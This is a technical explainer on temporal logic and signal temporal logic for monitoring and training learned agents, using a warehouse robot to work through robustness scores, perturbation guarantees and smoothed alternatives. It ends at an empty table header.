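# Quantitative temporal logic for monitoring and shaping the behaviour of learned agents

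## Rules about whole trajectories

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for specifying the order and timing of events. A typical requirement it can express is "The robot always keeps half a metre from people and reaches the shelf within ten seconds." Philosophers and logicians devised the first versions in the mid-twentieth century, and computer scientists have used the logic since the late 1970s to specify what a correct program does. Engineers now also apply it to learned agents, which are robots and software whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit programming. Signal temporal logic (STL), a version popular in robotics, assigns each run of the agent a verdict of true or false and a number called its robustness.

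### A warehouse robot and its reward

A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse where people also work is an example of an agent. At each step it is in some state, which might consist of its own position and those of people nearby, and it takes an action, such as rolling forward one metre. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns its sensor readings into its next action. One run produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. Logicians call this a trace, and engineers call it a signal when the entries are real numbers such as distances and speeds.

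The standard model of such a situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. If the robot turns left at a junction, for example, its chance of meeting a trolley is the same whichever way it came. The reward is a number the designer attaches to each state, perhaps +1 for the loading dock and −10 for contact with a person. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy whose trajectories have a high return, which is the sum of the rewards along each one.

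Designers usually discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 after a hundred steps and 0.13 after two hundred. Discounting favours quick deliveries and keeps the sum finite when a run has no end.

The robot must now fetch the parcel from the shelf and then deliver it to the dock, without entering the aisle in between. It may enter the aisle before the fetch or after the delivery. In this example, the state is the robot's position, the three places adjoin one another, and a run consists of three visits. The designer may choose any rewards S, A and D for being at the shelf, in the aisle and at the dock. Four of the possible runs are enough to show the difficulty.

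| Run | Errand done? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| aisle, shelf, dock | yes | A + γS + γ²D |
| shelf, dock, aisle | yes | S + γD + γ²A |
| shelf, aisle, dock | no | S + γA + γ²D |
| dock, shelf, aisle | no | D + γS + γ²A |

A reward that expresses the errand has to rank both successful runs above both failures. For "aisle, shelf, dock" to beat "shelf, aisle, dock", A must be larger than S. For "shelf, dock, aisle" to beat "shelf, aisle, dock", D must be larger than A. For "shelf, dock, aisle" to beat "dock, shelf, aisle", S must be larger than D. No three numbers satisfy all three conditions. Without discounting, the reward cannot distinguish the runs at all, since all four earn S + A + D. A designer could fix this small case by rewarding moves instead of places, with a bonus for going straight from shelf to dock. But this fails if a corridor separates the three places, because every visit then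 begins and ends in the corridor, and the moves in each visit are the same whatever came before.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of stating a task and proves that, for each of them, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward (one that does not depend on the history) can capture. Many tasks can still be captured, and the paper gives efficient procedures that construct a Markov reward where one exists and detect when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that these results are counterexamples and do not by themselves tell a designer which tasks will fail. This later paper studies tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and modal tasks. Dependence on history also arises outside warehouse puzzles. *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (Miao, Lu and colleagues,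 2023) reports it in applications such as autonomous driving, financial trading and medical diagnosis.

The designer can put the missing history into the state. If the state records whether the robot is carrying the parcel, the designer can penalise the aisle and reward the dock only when it is. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the same fix for an agent that has to visit items in a certain order and receives an image of its surroundings. The image shows which item the agent is on now but not which ones it has visited, so an extra variable tracks its progress. This is easy to do by hand for one errand, but with a page of interlocking rules it is easy to make mistakes in working out which facts about the past matter and how to update them. With temporal logic, the designer writes the rule about the whole trajectory, and an algorithm derives the memory from the rule.

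### Always, eventually, next, until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds its formulas from basic statements that are true or false in a single state. For the warehouse, these might be *shelf*, *dock*, *aisle*, *corridor* and *clear*, where *clear* means that no person is within half a metre. A labelling function maps each state to the set of basic statements true in it, which turns a trajectory into a sequence of labels. In a simulator this function is a few lines of code, but on a real robot it is a detector that makes mistakes. Much of the theory assumes the labels are correct. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) cites two exceptions that allow the labels to be uncertain.

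To the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies", LTL adds four operators. Each formula is true or false at a position in the trace, and the trace as a whole satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. Standard LTL concerns infinite traces, so in the examples below the last label repeats for ever. (Miao and colleagues use a variant for finite traces, which suits training runs that stop.)

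| Formula | True at a position when | Holds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| always *clear* | *clear* is true there and at every later position | clear, clear, clear | clear, not clear, clear |
| eventually *dock* | *dock* is true there or at some later position | corridor, shelf, dock | dock absent: corridor, shelf, corridor |
| next *dock* | *dock* is true at the very next position | shelf, dock, corridor | shelf, corridor, dock |
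| (not *aisle*) until *dock* | *dock* is true there or later, and *aisle* is false at every position before that | shelf, corridor, dock | shelf, aisle, dock |

"Until" is the operator people tend to misread. The last formula requires the robot to reach the dock at some point, so a robot that avoids the aisle but circles the corridor forever fails it. The formula places no condition on what happens after the robot reaches the dock. "Next" and "until" are the only temporal operators the logic needs, since "eventually p" is shorthand for "true until p" and "always p" is shorthand for "not eventually not p".

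The operators nest, and most of the logic's usefulness comes from that. "Always (*request* implies eventually *grant*)", an example in Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, holds when some grant follows every request, or coincides with it. "Always eventually *dock*" means that the robot returns to the dock again and again, without end. The errand becomes

eventually (*shelf* and ((not *aisle*) until *dock*)).

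This formula is true on the two successful runs in the first table and false on the two failures. No choice of S, A and D could separate the runs this way. The formula is also more lenient than some readers of the English sentence would expect. A robot that fetches the parcel, enters the aisle, returns to the shelf and then delivers without entering the aisle again satisfies it, because "eventually" needs only one good attempt. The English sentence is ambiguous about whether the first attempt must succeed, so an author writing the formula has to choose. An author who wants the first attempt to count can write "(not *shelf*) until (*shelf* and ((not *aisle*) until *dock*))".

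### Violations that show and violations that never do

A robot can break some rules at a definite moment. If it comes within 0.4 metres of a person at step twelve, the first twelve steps are enough to show that "always *clear*" is false, whatever the robot does later. Other rules, such as "eventually *dock*", can't be broken at any particular step. A robot that has idled in the corridor for a year has still not violated that rule, because it might dock tomorrow.

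Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalised this distinction in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and any trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, and every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies it. Their examples of liveness include a program terminating and every request for service eventually being met.

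Many useful formulas combine safety and liveness. "(Not *aisle*) until *dock*" has a safety part, which the robot breaks by entering the aisle too early, and a liveness part, which it breaks only by never reaching the dock. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the dock within ten seconds" is a safety property because the robot has broken it once ten seconds pass without it reaching the dock. Warehouse work has deadlines, so much of what looks like liveness in a robot's instructions is probably safety with an unwritten time limit. This matters for monitoring because no observer can tell from what has happened so far that a pure liveness rule has been broken.

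### Reading a trace one step at a time

A formula describes a whole trace, but a robot produces its trace piece by piece. A finite automaton bridges the two. It is a machine with a handful of internal states that reads one label at a time and moves between them according to fixed transitions. For the errand, three states suffice:

- q₀, no fetch in progress. On *shelf* the automaton moves to q₁; on anything else it stays.
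- q₁, parcel fetched. On *dock* it moves to q₂, on *aisle* back to q₀, and otherwise it stays.
- q₂, errand done. It stays there whatever comes, and it accepts the trace.

Take the trace corridor, shelf, aisle, shelf, corridor, dock. Starting in q₀, the automaton stays in q₀ on the corridor, moves to q₁ at the shelf, falls back to q₀ in the aisle, returns to q₁ at the second shelf visit, stays there through the corridor and reaches q₂ at the dock. At no point does it need the earlier labels. Everything about the past that bears on the errand is in the current q. (For the stricter formula, the aisle would lead from q₁ to a fourth state with no way out.)

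On an infinite trace, reaching a state once may not be enough, for example when a robot must patrol two offices forever. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, though the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Vardi (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, dates this result to his work with Pierre Wolper between 1983 and 1986.

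The automaton also fixes the problem with the reward. Pairing each state of the MDP with the current state of the automaton gives the product MDP, in which "at the junction, in q₀" and "at the junction, in q₁" are different states. Manganaris and colleagues describe the added automaton state as a minimal "memory" for objectives that depend on history. In the product MDP, a reward of 1 for entering q₂ and 0 for everything else gives the two good runs in the first table returns of γ² and γ, and the two bad runs returns of 0. Reward machines, a widely used training method, build on the same idea.

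### From programs to signals

Arthur Prior, a philosopher who worried about free will and divine foreknowledge, developed tense logic in the 1950s, and Hans Kamp added a version of "until" in 1968. Pnueli brought temporal logic to computing in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). He was concerned with software such as operating systems, which should never halt and so can't be judged by whether they compute the right final output. He used only "eventually" and "always" ("next" and "until" were added later), mentioned robot-driving programs as systems the approach would fit, and set aside whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds. By 1990, metric temporal logic addressed timing by attaching time intervals to the operators. No algorithm can decide in general whether a formula in the full logic is satisfiable, but Alur et al. recovered decidability in 1996 by forbidding intervals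 that consist of a single instant, as in "exactly five seconds later". Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check simulated electronic circuits. Because circuit voltages vary continuously, they added numerical inequalities as basic statements. One of their later examples requires a signal x to stay below 6 in absolute value at all times and, whenever a trigger rises, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300.

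The sentence about the half metre and the ten seconds goes into STL almost word for word. Let d be the distance to the nearest person and s the distance to the shelf, both in metres, and let "reach" mean coming within 0.2 metres:

always (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) and eventually[0,10] (0.2 − s ≥ 0).

Each inequality is a predicate, and the whole formula is a specification: every trajectory either satisfies it or violates it.

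### What to do with a specification

An engineer can use a specification to monitor a learned policy, block some of its actions, or train it. Monitoring requires a runtime monitor, a program that evaluates the formula on the trajectory as the robot produces it and alerts an operator or triggers a stop. The policy can remain a black box because the monitor needs only the labels or signals. Blocking requires a shield, a component between the policy and the motors that removes or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. Shielding is more demanding because someone has to supply enough knowledge of the warehouse to tell where an action could lead.

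Training is the only one of the three that changes the policy. The designer turns the specification into a reward, hoping to raise the satisfaction probability, the chance that a trajectory produced by the policy satisfies the formula. A reward based only on a true-or-false verdict at the end of each run gives the learning algorithm very little information. An untrained robot may fail thousands of times in a row, and the verdict is "false" whether it stopped just short of the shelf or at the far end of the building.

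## Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

STL can separate those two failures because its predicates are numerical inequalities, which can fail by different amounts. If the rule allows 0.3 metres, a robot that stops 0.4 metres from the shelf exceeds the limit by 0.1 metres, and one that stops 3 metres away exceeds it by 2.7. The robustness score combines such margins, operator by operator, into one number for the whole run.

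### The grammar and the scoring rules

A predicate in STL has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and f is any function that returns a real number. The full grammar is short:

φ ::= true | f(x) ≥ 0 | not φ | φ and ψ | φ until[a,b] ψ

Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas. The interval [a,b] is relative to the time of evaluation, so at time t the interval [0,10] runs from t to t + 10. As in LTL, the other operators are shorthand for combinations of these.

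Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, derive the score from the ordinary true-or-false meaning of these formulas. They write true as +1 and false as −1. "Not" then changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and a predicate contributes the sign of f(x). To get the score they keep every rule except the one for predicates, which now contribute f(x) itself. With ρ(φ, t) for the score of φ at time t, the rules are:

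| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | the value of f(x) at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over t ≤ t″ < t′ |

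"True" scores +∞, and the score of a whole trajectory is the score at time 0. The "until" rule is easier to follow as a search over candidate moments t′ at which ψ might come true. Each candidate's score is the lower of ψ's score at t′ and φ's lowest score before t′, and the formula's score is the highest of these. Papers differ on whether φ must also hold at t′ itself, but either convention works if the verdict and the score both follow it.

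Testing and monitoring tools still use this version most, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), although researchers have proposed many replacements for the minimum and maximum, mainly for training.

Computing the score also requires a long enough trajectory. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, compute the required length, called the horizon, recursively. A predicate has horizon 0. "Not" leaves the horizon unchanged, and "and" and "or" take the longer of their parts' horizons. Each temporal operator adds the end of its interval to the longest horizon inside it. So "always[0,60] (*request* implies eventually[0,10] *shelf*)" has a horizon of 70 seconds, because a request at the end of the minute gives the robot ten more seconds to respond. "Always" with no interval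 has an infinite horizon, and no finite run can confirm it. The warehouse rule therefore needs an end time before a finished run can be scored. A live monitor needs other methods because it has to work before the readings are complete.

### Five readings in the warehouse

Suppose that the robot records one reading per second for five seconds, with d the distance to the nearest person and s the distance to the shelf. The rule is

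always[0,4] (d − 0.5 ≥ 0) and eventually[0,4] (0.3 − s ≥ 0),

which has a horizon of 4 seconds, so readings at times 0 to 4 are enough.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (m) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| s (m) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 − s | −2.7 | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the second row of margins, 0.3, which comes from the closest approach at time 3. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the fourth row, 0.2, from the arrival at time 4. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the run scores 0.2 and the rule holds.

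If the person steps towards the robot at time 3, so that d is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the margin at that time becomes −0.1. "Always" and the whole run then both score −0.1, even though the robot still reaches the shelf. If the person doesn't step closer but the robot halts 0.4 metres from the shelf, "eventually" and the whole run both score −0.1. A robot that never leaves its starting place scores −2.7.

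The "until" operator gives a weaker rule, "(d − 0.5 ≥ 0) until[0,4] (0.3 − s ≥ 0)", which requires the robot to keep its distance only until it reaches the shelf. For the original readings, the candidate moments 0 to 4 score −2.7, −1.7, −0.7, −0.1 and 0.2. The last score is the smaller of 0.2 (the shelf margin at time 4) and 0.3 (the worst clearance margin before time 4). The rule takes the highest score, 0.2, so the two rules agree on this run. If a person is standing beside the shelf, 0.2 metres from the robot, at time 4, the "always" rule scores −0.3, but the "until" rule still scores 0.2 because it does not restrict clearance at the moment of arrival.

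### How large a disturbance leaves the verdict unchanged

The score is sound, meaning that a positive score guarantees that the formula holds and a negative score guarantees that it fails. This follows from the scoring rule for each operator. The score of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' scores, which is negative exactly when at least one of them is, just as an "and" fails exactly when at least one of its parts fails. Likewise, the score of an "or" is the maximum, which is positive exactly when at least one of its parts' scores is.

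A formula and its negation can both have a robustness score of zero. For example, a robot exactly half a metre from a person satisfies "d − 0.5 ≥ 0" and violates "not (d − 0.5 ≥ 0)", but both formulas score 0. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, define soundness so that a score of zero counts as satisfaction, and Donzé and Maler likewise treat the sign of zero as positive. It is safer to conclude nothing from zero, as Fainekos and Pappas (2009) do in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

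In that paper, Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two trajectories as the largest gap between them at any moment. The true margin of a run is its distance from the set of trajectories with the opposite verdict. Computing this directly is usually impractical because the set of satisfying trajectories has no convenient description. Their main result is that the absolute value of the recursive score, |ρ|, never exceeds the true margin. Any trajectory that stays closer than |ρ| to the recorded one at every moment therefore gets the same verdict.

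The reason is that minima and maxima don't amplify changes. If every number going into a minimum or maximum shifts by less than 0.2, the result also shifts by less than 0.2. Changing a sign doesn't affect the size of a shift. So if every predicate value in the worked example moves by less than 0.2, the score of the whole formula moves by less than 0.2 and stays above zero. For example, if the sensor misread each distance by up to 0.15 metres, the true clearance was still at least 0.65 metres and the robot finished at most 0.25 metres from the shelf, so there was no violation at any of the five readings.

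This argument works for any predicates, but it bounds the change in their values. Donzé and Maler state the theorem in that form. Fainekos and Pappas bound the change in the state itself, which requires each predicate to score the state by its signed distance to the edge of the region where the predicate is true, positive inside and negative outside.

Other predicates need a limit on how fast they can change. Suppose each predicate's function f is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than a constant times the change in the state. If L is the largest of these constants in the formula, a state disturbance smaller than |ρ|/L can't change the verdict. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows that Lipschitz predicates make the whole score Lipschitz, again because minima and maxima preserve the property. For a predicate that is a weighted sum of state variables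 plus a constant, the Lipschitz constant depends on the weights, so the corresponding bound in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) contains the predicates' coefficients.

Even plain distances need this care. Suppose the warehouse's tracking system can misplace both the robot and the person by up to some error. The gap between them can then change by up to twice that error, so L is 2, and the guarantee covers position errors below 0.1 metres, half the score. The true limit for this run is 0.15 metres, so the guarantee is cautious. A designer who writes the clearance rule as d² − 0.25 ≥ 0 gets the same verdicts, but the margin at the closest approach is 0.39 instead of 0.3. Someone who read 0.39 as metres would think a 0.35 metre error in the gap was harmless, though the person could be only 0.45 metres away.

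For some formulas, the score is even more conservative. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that is constantly 0 and a rule that it must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything from −2 to 2, so the true margin is 2. The score is only 1, because each range has an edge at distance 1 from the signal. Their second example requires the signal to always be either at least zero or at most zero. No signal can break this rule, yet the constant signal scores 0. The score equals the true margin for satisfied formulas that use only "and" and "always", but it can be smaller for formulas that use "or", "eventually" or "until".

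The readings also don't measure the distance between sample times. At times 2 and 3 the person was 0.9 and 0.8 metres away. If the distance can change by a metre per second, it could have shrunk to 0.35 metres in between, and the continuous motion would have broken a rule that the five readings satisfy. Fainekos and Pappas therefore extend a verdict from samples to a continuous signal only if the signal cannot move further between samples than the score allows and the samples are dense enough for the formula's time intervals.

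### Metres, seconds and battery charge

Both clauses of the warehouse rule are in metres. Suppose the designer adds a third, that the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) must always be at least 2 seconds. If a run clears the distance rule by 0.3 metres and the new clause by 0.2 seconds, its robustness score is the minimum, 0.2. If the designer switches from seconds to milliseconds, the second margin becomes 200 and the score becomes 0.3. The run still satisfies the rule, but the change of units has changed both the score and the clause that determines it.

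Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, trace this problem to the standard STL definition. Each predicate's score is in the unit of the quantity it compares, so the score of a formula that mixes units has no direct physical meaning. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives a small example. A robot's position (0 to 10) must exceed 5, and its battery level (0 to 100) must exceed 30. When the robot is at position 6, the score is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or at 100.

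The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its variable. At position 6 the position margin becomes 0.1, and a battery at 31 gives a margin of 0.01, so the nearly empty battery now determines the score. But the choice of range matters. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a paper on finding inputs that make a system break its requirements, considers a rule that limits both a car's speed and its engine's revolutions per minute. Scaling by a range wide enough for both predicates turns a raw score of 45 into about 0.02, which looks like a near violation although the speed is far from its limit. The paper's method instead scales by the range of the clause that determines the score.

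Differences in scale between predicates can change which run scores higher, even when all the units match. Suppose one run has a clearance margin of 0.3 and a shelf margin of 0.2, and another has 0.15 and 0.25. The first run scores higher, 0.2 against 0.15. If the designer multiplies the clearance predicate by ten, which doesn't affect when it is true, the scores become 0.2 and 0.25 and the second run scores higher. Multiplying every predicate by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, since it multiplies every score by that number (a property that Varnai and Dimarogonas call scale-invariance).

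Thresholds can distort scores too. In *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022), the signals typically stay between −3 and 3, so the predicates "x is at least 10" and "x is at least ten million" are both false almost everywhere, yet their scores differ by orders of magnitude. The paper passes each predicate's value through the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1 and keeps its sign. The perturbation guarantee still holds because the function never enlarges a difference, but the guarantee becomes more conservative for large margins.

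Every normalisation method sets how much one clause's units count relative to another's. In the battery example, one unit of position now counts as much as ten points of charge. The logic doesn't determine this ratio, so the designer has to choose it.

### On time, but barely

In the worked example, the robot comes within range of the shelf at time 4, the last moment the rule allows. If it sets off one second later, the shelf distances become 3.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, and the shelf clause drops from 0.2 to −0.1. The perturbation guarantee still holds, because the delay changes some readings by a full metre, which is more than the guarantee covers. But the guarantee doesn't help an engineer who is worried about delays.

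Donzé and Maler object that the ordinary score, which they call space robustness, does not measure how much delay a signal can tolerate. They compare three signals that must become positive at some time within an interval. One is positive for much of the interval, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the interval ends. All three reach the same peak and so get the same score, though a slight delay would make the third fail.

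Their alternative, time robustness, measures how far events can shift in time. For delays, a predicate's score at time t is how long it has already had its current truth value, positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The usual rules for "not", "and" and "until" then apply. A mirror-image version for early events measures forward from t.

A faster run might have shelf distances of 3.0, 1.0, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. Both this run and the original have a space robustness of 0.2 on the shelf clause, but their time robustness differs. The shelf predicate becomes true at time 4 in the original run, so its time robustness is 0. In the faster run it has been true since time 2, which gives a time robustness of 2 seconds, so the robot would still reach the shelf by the deadline if it were delayed by two seconds.

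Donzé and Maler also combine the two measures by measuring how long a run can be delayed while keeping a given spatial margin. The faster run can be delayed by two seconds if any margin is acceptable, by one second if the margin must be at least 0.1 metres, and not at all if it must be at least 0.2 metres.

Real delays rarely affect everything equally; for example, a robot may be late while the people around it are on time. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes synchronous shifts, which move all the predicates together, from asynchronous shifts, which move each one separately. It also corrects the original definition, in which the score of a single predicate referred to the truth of the whole formula. Both measures are sound, with zero again inconclusive, and the synchronous one is always at least as large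 in magnitude. In one example, "p or q" stays true from step 5 to step 9, which gives a synchronous robustness of at least 4 at step 5. The asynchronous value is only 1, because neither predicate stays true for more than one further step. Rodionova and colleagues found that the synchronous version took less computation when designing a controller, but it is the wrong measure when the robot alone may be late.

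### Neither a probability nor a measure of harm

A robustness score describes one trajectory, which either satisfied the rule or didn't, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the robot had a 20 per cent chance of satisfying it. Satisfaction probability describes a policy, and estimating it takes many trajectories or a model of the system.

A high robustness score doesn't necessarily mean that the system is safer, even over the next second. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, argue that the usual predicate scores ignore how the system moves. A 0.3-metre margin is plenty for a robot moving slowly along an aisle but very little for a loaded one at full speed. For self-driving cars, they replace the predicate's margin with a forecast. A program samples many possible short-term futures for the car, combines them with predicted or recorded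 movements of the other vehicles, and calculates how often the predicate keeps its present truth value. It then scales the result to lie between −1 and 1, with a minus sign if the predicate is false now. Because this calculation is slow, they use a trained statistical model to predict the result while the car is driving. A trajectory planner that used these scores followed traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recorded data.

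This is closer to a probability, but it is not the chance of keeping a rule throughout, because the forecast averages over the time steps. If half of the sampled futures each break the rule at one of their ten steps, the average is 95 per cent, but the chance of keeping the rule at all ten steps is 50 per cent.

The score is also a poor guide to harm. A distance can't fall below zero, so the clearance clause of the warehouse rule can't score below −0.5. A robot that hits someone at time 3 and goes on to the shelf scores −0.5, which is higher than the −2.7 for a robot that stays parked 3 metres from the shelf with everyone at a safe distance. The duration of a violation doesn't affect the score, so a single reading of 0.4 metres and a whole run at 0.4 metres both give −0.1. The speed of a collision doesn't affect it either, because no predicate includes speed. A designer who wants the collision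 to rank below the missed delivery could multiply the clearance predicate by ten, which turns −0.5 into −5. The score would then no longer be in metres, and the ranking of ordinary runs would also change.

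## Smoothed and averaged robustness scores

A robot can give people more room without raising its robustness score. In the five-second warehouse run, it comes within 0.8 metres of a person at time 3, and the run scores 0.2 because of the margin at the shelf. If a wider path increases that distance to 1.2 metres, the clearance clause rises from 0.3 to 0.4, now limited by the reading at time 2, but the run still scores 0.2. A learning algorithm that receives only the score therefore gets no signal favouring the wider path.

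Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. The score of an "and" is the score of its lowest clause, so changes in the other clauses don't affect it unless one of them becomes the lowest. The same problem occurs across time, because "always" is an "and" over moments and "eventually" is an "or" over moments. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that replace the minimum and maximum with functions that depend on all the clauses. Each proposal needs only a formula for "and", because "not" still changes the sign and "p or q" is the same as "not (not p and not q)". Below, ρ₁ to ρₙ are the scores of n clauses, and ρmin and ρmax are the lowest and highest of these scores.

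### Log-sum-exp and its error

The most common replacement is log-sum-exp (LSE):

smooth maximum = (1/β) ln(exp(βρ₁) + ⋯ + exp(βρₙ))
smooth minimum = −(1/β) ln(exp(−βρ₁) + ⋯ + exp(−βρₙ))

The designer chooses the positive number β. Exponentials magnify differences, so the largest term dominates the sum, and it dominates more as β grows.

The smoothing error is at most ln(n)/β. Every term in the first sum is at most exp(βρmax), and at least one term equals it, so the sum lies between exp(βρmax) and n·exp(βρmax). Taking logarithms and dividing by β puts the smooth maximum between ρmax and ρmax + ln(n)/β. The same argument with the signs changed puts the smooth minimum between ρmin − ln(n)/β and ρmin. The error reaches its bound when all n scores are equal.

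The errors add up in a nested formula. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) shows that the smoothed score can fall below the exact one by at most the sum of ln(n)/β over the minima, and exceed it by at most the corresponding sum over the maxima. The warehouse rule has an "always" over five readings, an "eventually" over five and an "and" of two clauses. With β = 10, its smoothed score can be at most 0.23 too low or 0.16 too high. The original run scores 0.161 and the wider path 0.189, so the learner now gets a higher score for the wider path.

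LSE is not sound. With β = 1, "and" combines clause scores of 0.2 and 0.3 into −0.44, although both clauses hold. "Or" and "eventually" can instead give a positive score to a formula that fails. A large β reduces both errors but brings back the shadowing.

Li and colleagues also state that smoothing doesn't change which trajectory scores highest. A small example contradicts this. Suppose the robot chooses a position x, and two clauses have margins 2x and 1 − x. The exact minimum is highest at x = 1/3, but the smooth minimum with β = 10 is highest at x ≈ 0.356. The two positions agree only in the limit of large β.

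### Three kinds of average

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a softmax-weighted score, an average that gives low clauses exponentially more weight. It first measures how far each clause is above the lowest, relative to the lowest: rᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρmin)/ρmin. There are then three cases:

- If ρmin is positive, the score is the average of the ρᵢ with weights exp(−νrᵢ).
- If ρmin is negative, it is the average of ρmin·exp(rᵢ) with weights exp(νrᵢ). Every term in this average is negative, so the result is too.
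- If ρmin is zero, it is zero.

A larger ν brings the score closer to the plain minimum.

The arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) score comes from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. It requires signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If every clause has a positive score ρᵢ, the AGM score is the geometric mean of the numbers 1 + ρᵢ, minus 1. Otherwise it is the sum of the negative scores divided by n, the total number of clauses. For a satisfied "eventually", AGM averages the positive margins over the whole interval, so a robot that reaches the shelf sooner scores higher. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the score to continuous signals and proves that the extension is sound.

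Singh and Saha start from an identity for two numbers: their minimum is half of their sum minus their difference. Their smoothened-summation-subtraction score (SSS) generalises this to

(ρ₁ + ⋯ + ρₙ − δ·erf(μδ))/n, where δ = ρmax − ρmin.

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so the penalty is small when the clauses are close together and nearly δ when they are far apart. A log-sum-exp approximation replaces δ to make the whole expression smooth.

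The table shows the result of each formula for the same pairs of numbers, with the shelf score first and the clearance score second. The numbers are assumed to be already scaled for AGM, and the parameters are β = 10, ν = 3 and μ = 0.3. In the last column, the robot halts 0.1 metres short of the shelf limit, so the rule fails.

| Score for "and" | Original run (0.2, 0.3) | Wider path (0.2, 0.4) | Stopped short (−0.1, 0.3) |
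|---|---|---|---|
| Classical minimum | 0.200 | 0.200 | −0.100 |
| LSE | 0.169 | 0.187 | −0.102 |
| Softmax-weighted | 0.218 | 0.209 | −0.100 |
| AGM | 0.249 | 0.296 | −0.050 |
| SSS | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.073 |

SSS gives the failed run a positive score, because the good clearance outweighs the missed shelf. The softmax-weighted score goes down when the robot takes the wider path. With the shelf score fixed at 0.2, the softmax-weighted score peaks at a clearance score of about 0.285 and then falls back towards 0.2. SSS has a milder version of this fault, since raising the best clause's score slightly lowers the overall score once δ passes about 1.8.

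Averaged scores also don't guarantee that a disturbance smaller than the score will leave the verdict unchanged. AGM gives the original run a score of 0.249, but an error of 0.21 metres in the final shelf distance would break the rule. A monitor that needs a margin in metres should keep the classical score.

### Why the properties conflict

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no formula for "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once. An idempotent formula combines equal scores into the same score, so 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2.

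The proof needs only two clauses. Suppose the first scores 0 and the second is positive. Raising the first score slightly makes the "and" true, and lowering it slightly makes the "and" false, so a sound and continuous score for the "and" must equal 0 there. This holds for every positive second score, so the slope at (0, 0) in the direction of the second clause is zero. By symmetry, the slope in the direction of the first is also zero. If the function is smooth at (0, 0), raising both scores by a tiny ε should therefore leave the combined score at 0, to first order. But idempotence requires the combined score to be ε, so the function cannot be smooth at that point.

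Each designer therefore has to give up some desirable property. Varnai and Dimarogonas accept a weaker form of smoothness that allows kinks where two clauses tie for lowest. They also require that the score rise when any one of several equal clauses rises (shadow-lifting), that it stay between the lowest and highest clause, and that it scale with its inputs. They show that any sound, idempotent and weakly smooth score with these extra properties must sometimes fall when a clause improves, so the drop from 0.218 to 0.209 was unavoidable.

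| Score | Sound? | Smooth? | Responds to every clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
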